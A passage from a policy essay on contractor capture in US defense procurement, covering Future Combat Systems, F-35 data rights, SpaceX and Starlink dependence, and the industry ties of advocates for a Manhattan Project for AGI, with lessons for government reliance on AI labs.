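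Defense Secretary Robert Gates canceled the vehicles in April 2009, and the whole program ended that June. The Army had spent about $18 billion by then, according to IEEE Spectrum's *US Army's Future Combat Systems Program Formally Terminated*. Breaking Defense's *Total Cost To Close Out Cancelled Army FCS Could Top $1 Billion* (2012) reported that later bills brought the total to just under $20 billion. Only one of the 18 vehicles and drones, a small scouting robot, went into production, and the Pentagon's research agency had developed much of the robot's technology outside the program.

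### Was the contractor to blame?

The main counterargument is that the program would have failed under any management because of the Army's own decisions and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Most of the evidence comes from RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), an after-action study that the Army commissioned. General Eric Shinseki set out the vision of a lighter, faster force in 1999, four years before development began. In 2001 the Army halved the time for writing the requirements. It also set the vehicles' weight limit close to the most a C-130 can carry, despite experts' warnings. Officials had promised so much in public that they found it hard to back down.

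The central idea was that soldiers with better information would need less armor. Iraq and Afghanistan showed that the tactical intelligence achievable at the time could not replace physical protection. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions*, a separate audit with the same main title, records that Gates gave a similar reason. He said that the vehicles did not reflect the lessons of those wars, and he wanted more confidence in the design and technology before committing to vehicles that would cost more than $87 billion.

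RAND called the decision to use an integrator rational in its broad intent. The Army paid for the study, but that is not much reason to distrust a finding that the Army was mostly to blame.

This counterargument convincingly explains why the program failed. There is little sign that Boeing steered the Army toward goals it would not otherwise have had, so Future Combat Systems is weak evidence for the first form of capture. It is better evidence that delegation weakens the customer's judgment. In 2004, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that advises the Pentagon, warned that Army staff were trying to be both Boeing's teammates and its customer. Officials who helped make a decision are badly placed to call it a mistake later. Sharing responsibility also made it hard for the Army to withhold a fee, because Boeing could usually point to something the government had done.

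When an agency hires a company to run a program because it lacks expert staff, the shortage can get worse. The company's engineers gain the experience of running the program, while the agency's few experts spend their time helping to make decisions instead of checking them. Senior officers usually change jobs every three years, so the company's staff also know more of the program's history than its overseers do. By the time of the next program, the agency has even more reason to delegate. GAO therefore advised treating a proposal to use an integrator as a warning that the government may be attempting something it cannot manage.

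Expert staff are useful only if their superiors listen to them. In 2006 the Pentagon's independent cost analysts put the investment cost of Future Combat Systems 24 to 43 percent above the Army's estimate. No contractor was responsible when the Pentagon let the Army use its own lower figure in budget requests, or when the Pentagon skipped a second decision, planned for 18 months after the start, on whether the program was ready.

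### How Congress limited integrators

Before the cancellation, Congress barred integrators on major systems from having a direct financial interest in developing or building any part of those systems. The provision, in *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, covers contracts signed after 2006. It allows an exception if the defense secretary certifies that the integrator won the work competitively and that the Pentagon guarded against conflicts of interest, or if a subcontractor chose the integrator through a process the integrator did not control.

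A 2008 law went further. Since October 2010, it has barred the Pentagon from awarding a new integrator contract for a major system to any company that was not already doing that job on the same system in January 2008. It also required the Pentagon to maintain a workforce large and skilled enough to eventually stop using integrators. The workforce requirement was probably more important, because the Army had turned to Boeing for lack of engineers, and a ban does not supply them.

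The Coast Guard had already reached a similar conclusion. It announced in April 2007 that it would gradually take over management of Deepwater, its troubled fleet modernization program, from a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman.

The ban is narrow because a company developing or producing a major system counts as an integrator only if, at the time of the award, the Pentagon does not expect it to do a substantial part of the work itself. In 2007 the Pentagon told GAO that Boeing was a typical prime contractor because it did a substantial share of the development. Congress settled the matter for this program alone by declaring its prime contractor an integrator. An AI company that trained a model itself and also chose the chip suppliers, data providers and testers would probably fall outside the definition, although it could have as much influence as Boeing had.

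### The F-35 and the missing technical data

The Army could cancel Future Combat Systems because it did not yet depend on the program. The Pentagon cannot easily cancel the F-35, its main new fighter jet, because the American military already flies more than 800 and plans to buy about 1,700 more. Lockheed Martin makes the aircraft and manages much of the maintenance and parts supply. Pratt & Whitney makes the engine. The Pentagon's F-35 Joint Program Office oversees both companies.

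The latest official figures are in GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), published in June. The estimated cost of operating and maintaining the American fleet until 2088 is $1.6 trillion. Readiness has fallen well short of the program's goals:

| Share of time that aircraft can fly | Fiscal 2021 | Fiscal 2025 | Goal for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of their missions | 67% | 44% | 80% |
| All of their missions | 38% | 25% | 65% |

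Reaching the goal would take about $13.7 billion more than the military had planned to spend through fiscal 2031, mostly for parts and repairs.

Part of the trouble is that the government did not secure the technical data it needs to maintain the aircraft without Lockheed and its suppliers. In 2014 GAO warned that data a program does not plan for at the start may be unavailable or unaffordable later. It recommended that the Pentagon work out which data rights it owned, which data it needed and what that data would cost. The Pentagon agreed, but 12 years later it had not fully done so.

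Officials have since tried to recover the data piece by piece. In 2023 they told GAO that many projects to let military mechanics do more repairs had never started, often because the data cost too much or negotiations with suppliers took too long. By 2025 the aircraft had serious corrosion that the mechanics could not repair without contractors' help. The program office is still buying data in increments, and its 2025 recovery plan includes some money for this, but the plan does not address the underlying problem of access.

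The price is high because the office no longer has another seller to turn to. Suppose a supplier expects to make $4 billion in profit from maintenance that only it can do. It has no reason to sell the data for less than that. If another company could do the work for $5 billion less than the government now pays, buying the data would leave the government at most $1 billion better off. If the saving were only $3 billion, there would be no sale. Before the original award, the government could have made the data a condition of winning, and rival bidders would have had to weigh the future profit against the risk of losing the whole contract.

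The government also depends on contractors to know what it owns. Since 2012 it has held title to F-35 parts that are not installed on an aircraft, but it has no complete record of how many it bought or where they all are. During fiscal 2026, officials have been counting some of these parts using data that contractors provide on site visits.

### Paying a supplier that the Pentagon cannot replace

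Lockheed's fees reflect its position. From 2020 through 2023, the program office paid the company more than $114 million of about $269 million in available fees meant to improve readiness and the supply of parts, but both mostly stagnated or got worse. The payment thresholds were well below what the military services required, and officials could adjust the results for problems that were not Lockheed's fault. These adjustments moved the company into a higher payment band for readiness in 19 of 39 periods. Without adjustments, it would have earned about $60 million in total. GAO thought the adjustments followed the contract, so the weakness was in the contract's terms.

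Officials told GAO that Lockheed had "a lot of leverage in negotiations". In 2024 they set a parts-supply target of 77 percent. The target the year before had been 82 percent, and the actual figure had ended at 76. Lockheed earned about $3 million from the incentive, which the officials said they designed partly to keep the company in talks about the next contract. It is odd for a customer to pay a supplier to keep negotiating, even if the sum is trivial beside a $1.6 billion contract.

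Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Watchdog Blames Lockheed for Poor F-35 Maintenance* (2025) reported the Pentagon inspector general's conclusion that officials "did not consistently hold Lockheed Martin accountable". The inspector general wanted the services' readiness requirements written into the contracts. The Pentagon refused, partly because it could not change the current contract without lengthy negotiations.

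Lockheed does not deserve all the blame for the grounded jets. The program office says that the military put its money into buying aircraft early on and spent too little on parts and repair depots. Air Force officials attribute part of the drop in fiscal 2025 to accepting new jets before the software was ready. Dependence on one supplier does not always lead to poor results. According to Defense News' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026), Pratt & Whitney, which also has no rival on the F-35, has met its engine maintenance targets since 2022, after fixing problems that GAO had identified. Lock-in seems to have done the most damage to the government's ability to respond when things went wrong.

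### What the government would need from an AI company

Legal rights to a technology are worth little if the buyer cannot use it. When the Army ended Boeing's contract, it took over the operating software at the center of Future Combat Systems. The software ran on computers the Army had just canceled and, according to Breaking Defense, was compatible with nothing else.

For a frontier model, the equivalent of the F-35's technical data would be the model weights, the training code and data, and the records of failed experiments. The weights would let the government run the model, but to train a better one it would also need the rest and people who understood it. The government would get the best terms by asking for these materials while several labs still wanted the contract.

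The F-35 is supposed to fly until 2088, while a frontier model can be out of date within a year, so the government should get more frequent chances to switch suppliers with AI than with a fighter jet. Those chances are less useful if the project has paid for one lab's training runs and computing power and the other labs have fallen behind.

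## SpaceX and Starlink: a government that depends on one supplier

Lockheed's hold over the F-35 came largely from technical data that the Pentagon failed to buy. SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that Elon Musk founded and still runs, got its hold mostly by doing the work better and more cheaply than its rivals. The government used competition and fixed prices, the usual remedies for contractor capture, and both worked, but it still ended up with a single supplier for much of what it does in space.

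### How SpaceX won the work

In the 2000s NASA was preparing to retire the Space Shuttle and needed another way to supply the International Space Station. It decided to buy deliveries instead of designing a vehicle. NASA paid part of the development cost in fixed sums as companies reached milestones, and the companies put in their own money. In December 2008 it ordered 12 cargo flights from SpaceX for $1.6 billion and eight from Orbital Sciences for $1.9 billion. Each contract required at least 20 metric tons of cargo, so SpaceX charged about 16 percent less per ton.

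NASA saved far more on development. SpaceX spent about $300 million developing its Falcon 9 rocket. In 2011 NASA used its own cost model to estimate that this would have cost about $4 billion under the agency's traditional methods and $1.7 billion under a more commercial approach. The model was based on old NASA projects and may well overestimate costs, but probably not by enough to explain such a large gap.

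NASA bought astronaut flights the same way in 2014, this time from Boeing and SpaceX. Both had to meet the same requirements.

| | Boeing (Starliner) | SpaceX (Crew Dragon) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum award, 2014 | $4.2 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Price per seat, as NASA's inspector general estimated in 2019 | $90 million | $55 million |
| First flight with astronauts | June 2024 | May 2020 |

Starliner's first crew reached the station, but after thruster failures and helium leaks NASA sent the capsule home empty. The two astronauts returned in a Dragon nine months after launch. Boeing had agreed to a fixed price and absorbed about $2 billion in losses.

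NASA had tried hard to keep two suppliers. In 2019 its inspector general found that the agency had agreed to pay Boeing $287 million on top of the fixed prices, partly to keep Boeing in the program, according to several NASA officials. Boeing disputed the findings about its pricing. A buyer that fears losing its alternative supplier can end up paying more than the fixed price.

The price of a Dragon flight has since gone up. In September 2026 NASA awarded SpaceX $946 million for three more crew flights (Novelly 2026, *SpaceX congressional scrutiny looms*), or about $315 million per flight. That is $79 million per seat if each flight carries the usual four astronauts. Inflation since 2019 explains much of the increase, so the higher price is only weak evidence that SpaceX is exploiting its position.

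Military launch followed a similar path. Boeing and Lockheed Martin merged their government launch businesses in 2006 to form United Launch Alliance (ULA), which was then the only company launching the most important military satellites. SpaceX sued the Air Force in 2014 for the right to compete and won certification the next year. The Air Force said that SpaceX's first contract for these launches, at $83 million, cost about 40 percent less than earlier launches. In 2020 the Pentagon divided more than 30 heavy-lift launches between SpaceX and ULA (Strout, 2020, *SpaceX and ULA win massive national security launch contracts*), and ULA got the larger share. In the next round, in April 2025, SpaceX got 28 of 54 missions, ULA got 19 and Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin got seven.

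Cheap launches also allowed SpaceX to build Starlink, a satellite internet network. SpaceX began launching the satellites in 2019 and now has more than 11,000, with roughly 13 million subscribers, according to Reuters' *What is Starshield, SpaceX's military version of Starlink?* (2026). Starshield, the military version, adds stronger encryption and dedicated terminals. It has some satellites of its own, but its communications service uses the commercial network as its backbone. The Pentagon is Starshield's largest customer.

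### The threat to retire Dragon

On June 5, 2025, days after Musk left his White House job, he and President Trump quarreled publicly over a budget bill. Trump wrote that canceling Musk's government contracts and subsidies would be the easiest way to save money. Musk replied that SpaceX would immediately begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft, but withdrew the threat within hours.

The government could have sued SpaceX for breaking its contract, but it would still have needed a way to bring astronauts home. No other American spacecraft was ready to carry crews to the station, so the only alternative was Russia's Soyuz. Trump's threat was also hard to carry out. The Wall Street Journal reported that summer that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that most were too important to the Pentagon and NASA to cancel.

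A break with the US government would have hurt SpaceX too, since the government provides about 20 percent of its revenue. But SpaceX could have survived on the rest, and in 2025 NASA could not have kept its own crew flights going without SpaceX.

### What Starlink cost during the Iran war

The United States began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. Its weapons included LUCAS, a cheap attack drone that used a Starlink connection and circles over an area before diving at its target. Within weeks, SpaceX asked the Pentagon for more money, according to *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war* (Jeans, 2026). SpaceX executives said the Pentagon was paying about $5,000 per terminal for a service worth closer to $25,000.

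The drones flew, so SpaceX could argue that their use was more like its aviation subscription than its cheaper land service. Pentagon officials replied that the $25,000 was a monthly fee for aircraft, while a LUCAS drone used the connection for minutes or hours before destroying itself. The Pentagon paid anyway, which nearly doubled the cost of each drone from about $30,000.

No other company sold a comparable service, so if the Pentagon had refused, it would have had to fly fewer drones or fit them with something worse. Even at the new price, the drone was far cheaper than a cruise missile, so the military was still better off paying. A sole supplier can raise its price under those conditions. In April, during a ceasefire, officials reopened the question with the head of SpaceX's defense business, and the Pentagon's satellite communications office says it is looking for competitors.

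A second dispute involved more money. The Pentagon wanted to give ordinary Iranians a phone service that worked without a terminal on the ground, after Iranian authorities had confiscated terminals and jammed signals. Jeans found that SpaceX proposed charging up to $500 million to launch the service and $100 million a month to run it. The first year would have cost up to $1.7 billion, about 15 percent of Starlink's 2025 revenue. It is not clear whether the two sides ever agreed.

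Iran's own forces were using the network as well. According to *Iran used SpaceX's Starlink to command its forces and oversee drone attacks* (Ma, 2026), SpaceX could deactivate terminals in Iran, but dissidents depend on them to get around the government's internet controls. The Trump administration had itself smuggled in thousands of terminals. A company can therefore decide which Iranians stay online, which is a matter of foreign policy.

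### Who limits Starshield in Ukraine?

Ukraine has relied on Starlink since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Reuters reported that Musk ordered the service switched off in parts of the country that year as Ukrainian troops advanced, and that this disrupted a counteroffensive. The Pentagon bought Starshield partly so that its communications would not depend on one executive's decisions.

In October 2026, Ukrainian drones began to lose their Starshield connection above about 160 kilometers per hour. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) describes how this limited some of the most used drones, including the interceptors that Ukraine uses against Russia's jet-powered attack drones, to half their previous speed.

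The public accounts of who ordered the limit contradict each other:

- Musk said that the US government owns and controls Starshield, so any limit was up to the military or the president.
- Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth pointed to SpaceX's terms of service, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the decision rested with SpaceX.
- Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, according to Banco and Slattery (2026), in *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*. A senior official denied that the president had made any such request.
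- People familiar with the matter blamed Musk in CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*. The Wall Street Journal's sources also said that Musk gave the order, but disagreed about whether he had told Trump beforehand, according to Meduza's *Did Trump know Musk was about to restrict Ukraine’s military Starlink service?* (2026).

The anonymous accounts may not conflict, since someone in the White House could have asked for a limit and Musk could have agreed. Washington had a motive, because it was pressing Ukraine to stop bombing Russian refineries, and Trump blamed those attacks for high energy prices before the midterm elections. Musk had publicly given his own reason, that a commercial company should not provide a service for offensive attacks, though he was talking about Starlink, not Starshield.

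Trump then phoned Musk to ask him to lift the restrictions, according to the Journal's sources cited in Meduza's *Trump called Elon Musk to ask him to lift restrictions* (2026). If so, the president asked a contractor for something that, by Musk's account, the president could have ordered. Service recovered around October 24, but Ukraine reported new disruptions in November. SpaceX told Ukraine that it had imposed no limits and blamed a technical problem. On November 24, President Volodymyr Zelensky said the limits were still in place, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *SpaceX still restricting Starshield for Ukrainian forces, undermining air defense*.

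Two senior senators on the Foreign Relations Committee have told SpaceX to preserve its records, including the contract terms on speed limits, suspension and who may change the service, and asked who authorized the restrictions (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 2026). The contract terms ought to settle who had the authority, but an unclear arrangement can suit both sides. A president who wants to pressure an ally without saying so can let people blame the company, and the company can point to the president. It is very hard for outsiders to tell contractor capture from the opposite danger, a state that uses its suppliers to avoid accountability.

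### The end of Falcon 9

SpaceX is replacing Falcon 9 with Starship, a much larger rocket that it expects to be more efficient and more profitable. It no longer takes Falcon 9 bookings beyond the end of 2028, according to *A New Era for Space Launch?* (Dominik 2026). By late October 2026, Starship had flown 14 times and put payloads into orbit once. Many military satellites, as currently designed, don't fit Starship. When the Space Force, the military branch that buys these launches, recently tried to book three missions, SpaceX declined and no other company offered, according to Politico's reporting as summarized in *Pentagon blindsided as Musk's SpaceX disrupts military satellite program* (Boggioni 2026).

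SpaceX also plans to phase out Dragon, according to Slashdot's *As 'Falcon Heavy' Launches, SpaceX Plans Dragon and Falcon 9 Phase Out* (2026). Musk threatened this in anger in 2025, but it is now an ordinary business plan, with a replacement and some notice.

The government has little say in whether SpaceX keeps making Falcon 9s because it saved money by buying launches as a service, which left the design, the factory and the right to stop production with SpaceX. It can redesign satellites, book the remaining flights early or pay another company to expand, but it cannot build Falcon 9s itself. With a government-owned rocket, it could keep the production line open, probably at several times the price.

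SpaceX carried out 85 percent of US launches in 2025, according to Politico, and nearly 94 percent of orbital launches, according to American Enterprise Institute data. The second figure includes launches of SpaceX's own Starlink satellites, so it overstates the company's share of launches for other customers.

SpaceX's rivals are still in poor shape. Booster problems grounded ULA's Vulcan rocket earlier in 2026. In May, Blue Origin's New Glenn exploded on the company's only Florida launchpad, and it probably won't fly again until 2027. The head of an industry group told Novelly that Amazon's satellite internet network, Starlink's nearest competitor, is a year or two from operating. But Brigadier General Eric Zarybnisky, who oversees launch buying for the Space Force, told Politico that there were no missions he worried about being able to fly, and called the difficulties temporary while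 new providers get going.

The Pentagon has started to fund alternatives to SpaceX. In November it signed a conditional commitment to lend $150 million to Rocket Lab, a smaller launch company. A reserve program meant to guarantee the military access to commercial satellites in wartime has so far signed up only companies that monitor objects in space, and none that provide communications, according to *Militaries' reliance on SpaceX leaves wartime communications in one company's hands* (2026), from the small outlet YAC News.

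Money may not be enough if the rivals' suppliers are also overstretched. A November 2026 GAO report examined the companies that make the Pentagon's satellites and their parts. The Pentagon plans to spend $33 billion over five years on large groups of small satellites in low orbits, which are harder for an enemy to destroy than a few big ones. But commercial firms are buying the same electronics, raw materials and factory time, according to DefenseScoop's *Space industrial base stretched thin amid low-orbit satellite constellation shift, GAO says* (2026). Parts shortages have already delayed launches. GAO recommended central oversight of supply risks, clear leadership for that oversight and procedures for carrying it out, and the Pentagon and the Air Force agreed to all three.

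GAO planned to examine five programs but dropped two because their managers had not looked closely at their supply chains. One was the Space Data Network Backbone, a military communications network for which SpaceX holds a contract worth nearly $2.3 billion. The Pentagon therefore knows least about supply risks in a program for which it again chose SpaceX, the supplier it already depends on most.

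### Musk as government adviser

Musk joined the White House in January 2025 as a special government employee, a temporary status for outside experts. He was the public face of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which cut staff and contracts across the government, including at agencies that regulate his companies or buy from them. Federal conflict-of-interest law applied to him. The White House said he would step aside if a conflict came up, which left him to judge his own conflicts. He left at the end of May.

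His second role began on September 30, 2026. *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study* (Demarest, 2026) reports that Hegseth named Musk, former House speaker Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, to lead Project Meridian, a study of future warfare. Hegseth said the study would examine which capabilities the military must master and how to field the weapons it will need for decades. The findings are due within 120 days, around the end of January 2027.

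Musk and Luckey both run companies with large Pentagon contracts. Boeing shaped the Army's requirements in Future Combat Systems under a contract it had already won. Musk is advising before there is anything to bid on, and a recommendation to rely more on satellites or autonomous drones could create demand for what his company already sells. Nine current and former officials told Politico that the appointment raises conflict-of-interest concerns. According to YAC News, the Pentagon has said that MITRE, the nonprofit research organization that runs the study, applies safeguards.

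There is a reasonable case for asking him. SpaceX understands cheap launches and satellite networks better than anyone in government, and a study of future weapons would be poor if it left out the people building new ones. It would be safer to take their evidence but leave the recommendations to people with no financial interest in them.

SpaceX has won at least $10 billion in new government contracts since Musk left the White House in 2025, according to Democracy Defenders Fund, a left-leaning nonprofit. That total is poor evidence of favoritism, because SpaceX would have won many of those contracts under any president, often because no other company could do the work.

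### What Congress can do

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 and have promised to investigate Musk's businesses. Novelly reports that they will likely examine the Ukraine restrictions and how the military came to rely on SpaceX. House members from Silicon Valley had already promised in an October letter to scrutinize federal money for Musk's companies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They argued that arbitrary restrictions would also make foreign customers distrust other American technology companies.

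Congress can demand documents, hold hearings and attach conditions to funding. Senate appropriators have moved to bar noncompetitive awards of more than $100 million in two space programs, according to a headline beside SatNews' *GAO Finds Pentagon Lacks Coordinated View of Military Space Supply Chain Risks* (2026). SpaceX holds big contracts in both programs, the data network and a $4.2 billion project to track airborne targets from orbit. Such a rule helps most when a second company can bid, which could be years away for rockets and satellite internet.

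Musk seems aware of this. He wrote after the elections that he was "happy to cancel any that the government doesn't want". Trump has promised to protect him, so Congress would probably have to act without the administration's help.

### SpaceX buys xAI

In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI, the AI lab that Musk started in 2023 and the maker of the Grok models. The all-stock deal valued SpaceX at about $1 trillion and xAI at about $250 billion. Musk's main stated reason was a plan to run AI data centers in orbit, where sunlight is plentiful.

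The merger combined the country's dominant launch supplier with a frontier AI lab that already had an agreement with the Pentagon, so one company now sells the government launches, communications and AI models. SpaceX could offer them as a package, and officials who want to drop or criticize Grok might hesitate if they have a launch to book with the same firm. Nothing public suggests that SpaceX has linked its products in this way. But officials would have reason to worry that it might, because Musk made his Dragon threat in response to a political argument that had nothing to do with Dragon.

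The merger also gives xAI funding that does not depend on having the best model, because Starlink earned $11.4 billion in revenue in 2025. If AI computing moves into orbit, xAI's competitors might have to buy launches from its parent company. Google has chosen Blue Origin's New Glenn to launch an AI satellite in 2029, according to SatNews, and seems to be keeping an alternative to SpaceX.

### What carries over to AI

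A national AI project would also have few suppliers to choose from, and most of them would not need the government's money. SpaceX could hold firm on price because it had millions of other customers. Frontier labs also sell mainly to businesses and the public, so a threat to cancel a contract would worry them less than it worries Lockheed, which sells fighter jets only to governments.

The problem of fast product cycles applies even more strongly to AI. The military had years of warning about Falcon 9 and is still struggling. AI companies retire models much sooner, sometimes within a year or two of release, and an agency that has tested a model and built its procedures around it then has to start again. A contract can require the company to give long notice or keep an old model running, but the government has to ask for those terms before it signs.

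Some labs have a single controlling owner. Musk controls SpaceX, and Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the board can in principle dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board did so in 2023 but reversed the decision within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. A government that depends on a lab should ask who could actually overrule the lab's leader in a crisis.

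The main difference with AI is that several labs have comparable models. Building a rival to the Falcon 9 takes a factory, a launchpad and years of test flights, whereas the Pentagon found replacements for Anthropic's models within months. The labs also watch each other closely, and a lead often lasts only months. With three rivals that close behind, SpaceX could hardly have charged the Pentagon five times as much for a drone's internet connection.

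That advantage could disappear if a national project gave most of its chips to one lab. SpaceX's lead comes from a physical network that competitors would need years and billions of dollars to copy, and the nearest equivalent in AI is computing power.

Whether a lab can cut off a government's access to its model depends on where the model runs. SpaceX can slow Starshield remotely because the service runs on its satellites, and a lab that runs its model on its own servers has the same power over a government user. If the government holds a copy of the weights on its own machines, the lab cannot switch that copy off, although it can still refuse to supply the next version.

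## The calls for a Manhattan Project for AGI and who would profit

A government could create a dominant AI lab by accident if it gave one company most of its chips, but some advocates want to concentrate the work on purpose. Between June 2024 and April 2025, a former OpenAI researcher, a commission that advises Congress and a small research company each invoked the Manhattan Project in arguing for a national AI project. Their plans would send public money or favors to largely the same companies. Several of the people involved had investments or clients in the industry, though some of these ties prove much less than others.

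### A merger of the labs

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Two months later he published a 165-page online essay, *Situational Awareness*, predicting that AGI would arrive soon and lead quickly to superintelligence, AI much smarter than people. In the fourth chapter, *The Project*, he predicted that the government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power.

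Aschenbrenner did not think this required outright nationalization. The labs might form a joint venture with the government and the big cloud companies, or they might deal with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. Future Combat Systems and the F-35 are reasons to worry about that comparison. In his account, the government would keep the military uses, and the companies could sell civilian versions once the danger had passed. He cites Boeing as a precedent, since it built the B-47 and B-52 bombers with the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner.

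He did not say what the government would pay, who would own the model weights or who would check the work, calling such details "a story for another day". In a footnote he acknowledged that private companies make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. By that standard, he wrote, his version would be "unprecedentedly privatized".

Aschenbrenner's chapter can fairly be read as advocacy. He described his main claim as a forecast, but he also called the project the only sane option and thought an early start would be better. His strongest argument is about theft, since he doubted that any private company could keep its weights from Chinese spies without help from American intelligence agencies. He also objected to leaving a potential superweapon under the command of a chief executive, which makes his project partly a remedy for private control. Whether it would remedy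 that depends on the terms he left for later.

### What the commission asked Congress to buy

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made 32 recommendations, the lead one being that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. All 12 members approved the report.

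The commission asked Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", along with funding for "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies and others". It also wanted the defense secretary to give a "DX Rating" to items in what it called the artificial intelligence ecosystem.

Congress normally funds agencies one year at a time. Under a multiyear contract, the government commits to several years of purchases and usually has to pay the supplier if it cancels early. The Pentagon can already buy weapons this way, generally for up to five years, but only if the design is stable and the technical risks are not excessive. AGI has not been built and meets neither condition, which is presumably why the commission wanted broader authority.

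A company that has to order turbines and build a data center years in advance may charge less if a long contract assures it that its customer will still be there. But the government would be choosing its suppliers when it knew least about them. Leads among AI labs are short, so a five-year contract could easily outlast the lead that justified it.

The DX rating is more unusual. It is the highest level in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the rules that let the government put defense orders first. A manufacturer must fill a DX order before ordinary orders, even earlier ones. Chips and electrical transformers have had long waiting lists, so priority could be worth as much to a lab as the contract itself.

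That advantage would delay other customers' orders. An electric utility might get its transformers later, and a lab outside the project might get its chips later. If the rating covered only the project's own contractors, it could push rival labs out of the race and leave the government with a single supplier, which it should want to avoid.

The commission named the kinds of companies to pay, but it did not set a price or rules on competition. It also did not say who would own or test the resulting model. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who has said he proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) that the commission had largely left the method to the executive branch. But he also said, "It has to be contract vehicles with AI companies."

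Kuiken added that the Manhattan Project and Apollo were also carried out through contracts with industry. They were, but DuPont accepted a one-dollar fee and no patent rights for its work on the Manhattan Project, and the government owned the plutonium plants. The commission used the project's name without proposing similar terms for AI labs.

### Paying the investors

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the research company Gladstone AI, gave much more thought to the money. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists, most of them anonymous. They concluded that the Energy Department would probably have to oversee a national project, but that the government should not run it day to day. The labs would do the technical work in a public-private partnership.

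They doubted that the government could pay for everything. The largest cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost 20 percent of federal discretionary spending. So private investors would keep paying to make the models more capable, and the government would pay for security, oversight and research on keeping the systems under control, all of which investors have little reason to fund.

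In return, investors would receive the profits from any model the project could safely sell, and perhaps tax breaks. Harris and Harris suggested in a footnote that the labs could merge and divide the revenue according to their market values at the time. They admitted this carries "a real risk of regulatory capture".

If three labs worth $900 billion, $600 billion and $300 billion merged into a project that brought in $100 billion a year, and split the money in proportion to their values, they would receive $50 billion, about $33 billion and about $17 billion. If investors heard before the merger that Washington favored the largest lab, and its value rose to $1.5 trillion, its share would become $62.5 billion a year, although its technology was no better. The other two would lose $12.5 billion a year between them. Every lab would have a reason to court officials before the deal closed, because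 a hint from an official could be worth billions.

Harris and Harris have better ideas on oversight. Insiders told them that some labs use their policy teams to filter what officials hear, so they want the project's overseers to talk directly and constantly to the researchers. They also want protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report problems. These measures would address the weakness at the nuclear weapons laboratories, where officials often depended on the operators for information. Harris and Harris also say the project would need outside specialists in auditing and evaluation, which might include companies like their own.

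### Aschenbrenner's fund

Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund, also named Situational Awareness, at the same time as the essay. According to Goldman's Fortune profile of him (2025), the fund's first backers included the investor Nat Friedman and the founders of the payments company Stripe. In June 2025 the fund disclosed stakes in companies including the chip companies Intel and Broadcom and the power company Vistra. By October it managed more than $1.5 billion.

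If Congress spent trillions on chips and power, shares like these would probably rise. In a podcast interview tied to the launch, Aschenbrenner said an investor could "maybe make 100x" if markets took AGI into account. His fund could also profit without a national project, because readers who believed his forecast might buy the same shares.

Aschenbrenner's financial interest has since shifted. His fund lost 65 percent after fees in the third quarter of 2026. Even so, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports that his letter to investors backed Anthropic and predicted that the chip company Nvidia would lose its competitive advantage. Anthropic was the fund's largest private holding before the lab went public in November, according to the Taiwanese news article *季虧65%仍喊多 AI股神信件點名輸家* (黃, 2026). A forced merger of the labs might now cost his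 investors money, depending on what the government paid Anthropic's shareholders.

### Commissioners with ties to the industry

Jacob Helberg, a member of the China commission, was a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the Pentagon. A November 2024 Reuters story carried by ThePrint gave him that title when it quoted him in support of the AGI recommendation. Earlier that year, he organized a conference and private dinner in Washington for more than 100 technology executives and investors to build support for a more hawkish response to China's progress in AI, according to NYU's *A.I. Leaders Press Advantage With Congress as China Tensions Rise* (2024).

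Helberg's investments became public the following May, when he was about to join the State Department. Bloomberg Tax's *Ex-Palantir Adviser to Keep SpaceX, OpenAI Stakes in Trump Role* (2025) reported that he planned to keep stakes in OpenAI, SpaceX and the weapons company Anduril. *Tech Insider Helberg Poised to Shape U.S. Foreign Policy While Retaining Tech Portfolio* (Shaw, 2025) reported that he acknowledged a heightened risk of conflicts of interest. This does not establish which of the investments he held when the commission voted.

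Kuiken is now the commission's vice chair. His official biography, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Mike Kuiken, Vice Chair, 2026 Report Cycle*, lists an advisory firm for founders, chief executives and investors, and a seat on Anthropic's National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council. An undated profile, the 21st Century China Center's *Mike Kuiken*, mentions consulting for leaders in AI and defense while he was a commissioner. Without starting dates for this work, it is unclear whether he had AI clients when he proposed the program.

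The ten other commissioners also approved the report, so these ties can't explain the whole vote. They could better explain how the idea came up and why the commission named particular kinds of companies. A member with the same ties could also have proposed the idea in good faith. The commission could have removed much of the doubt by publishing its members' relevant clients and investments beside the recommendation.

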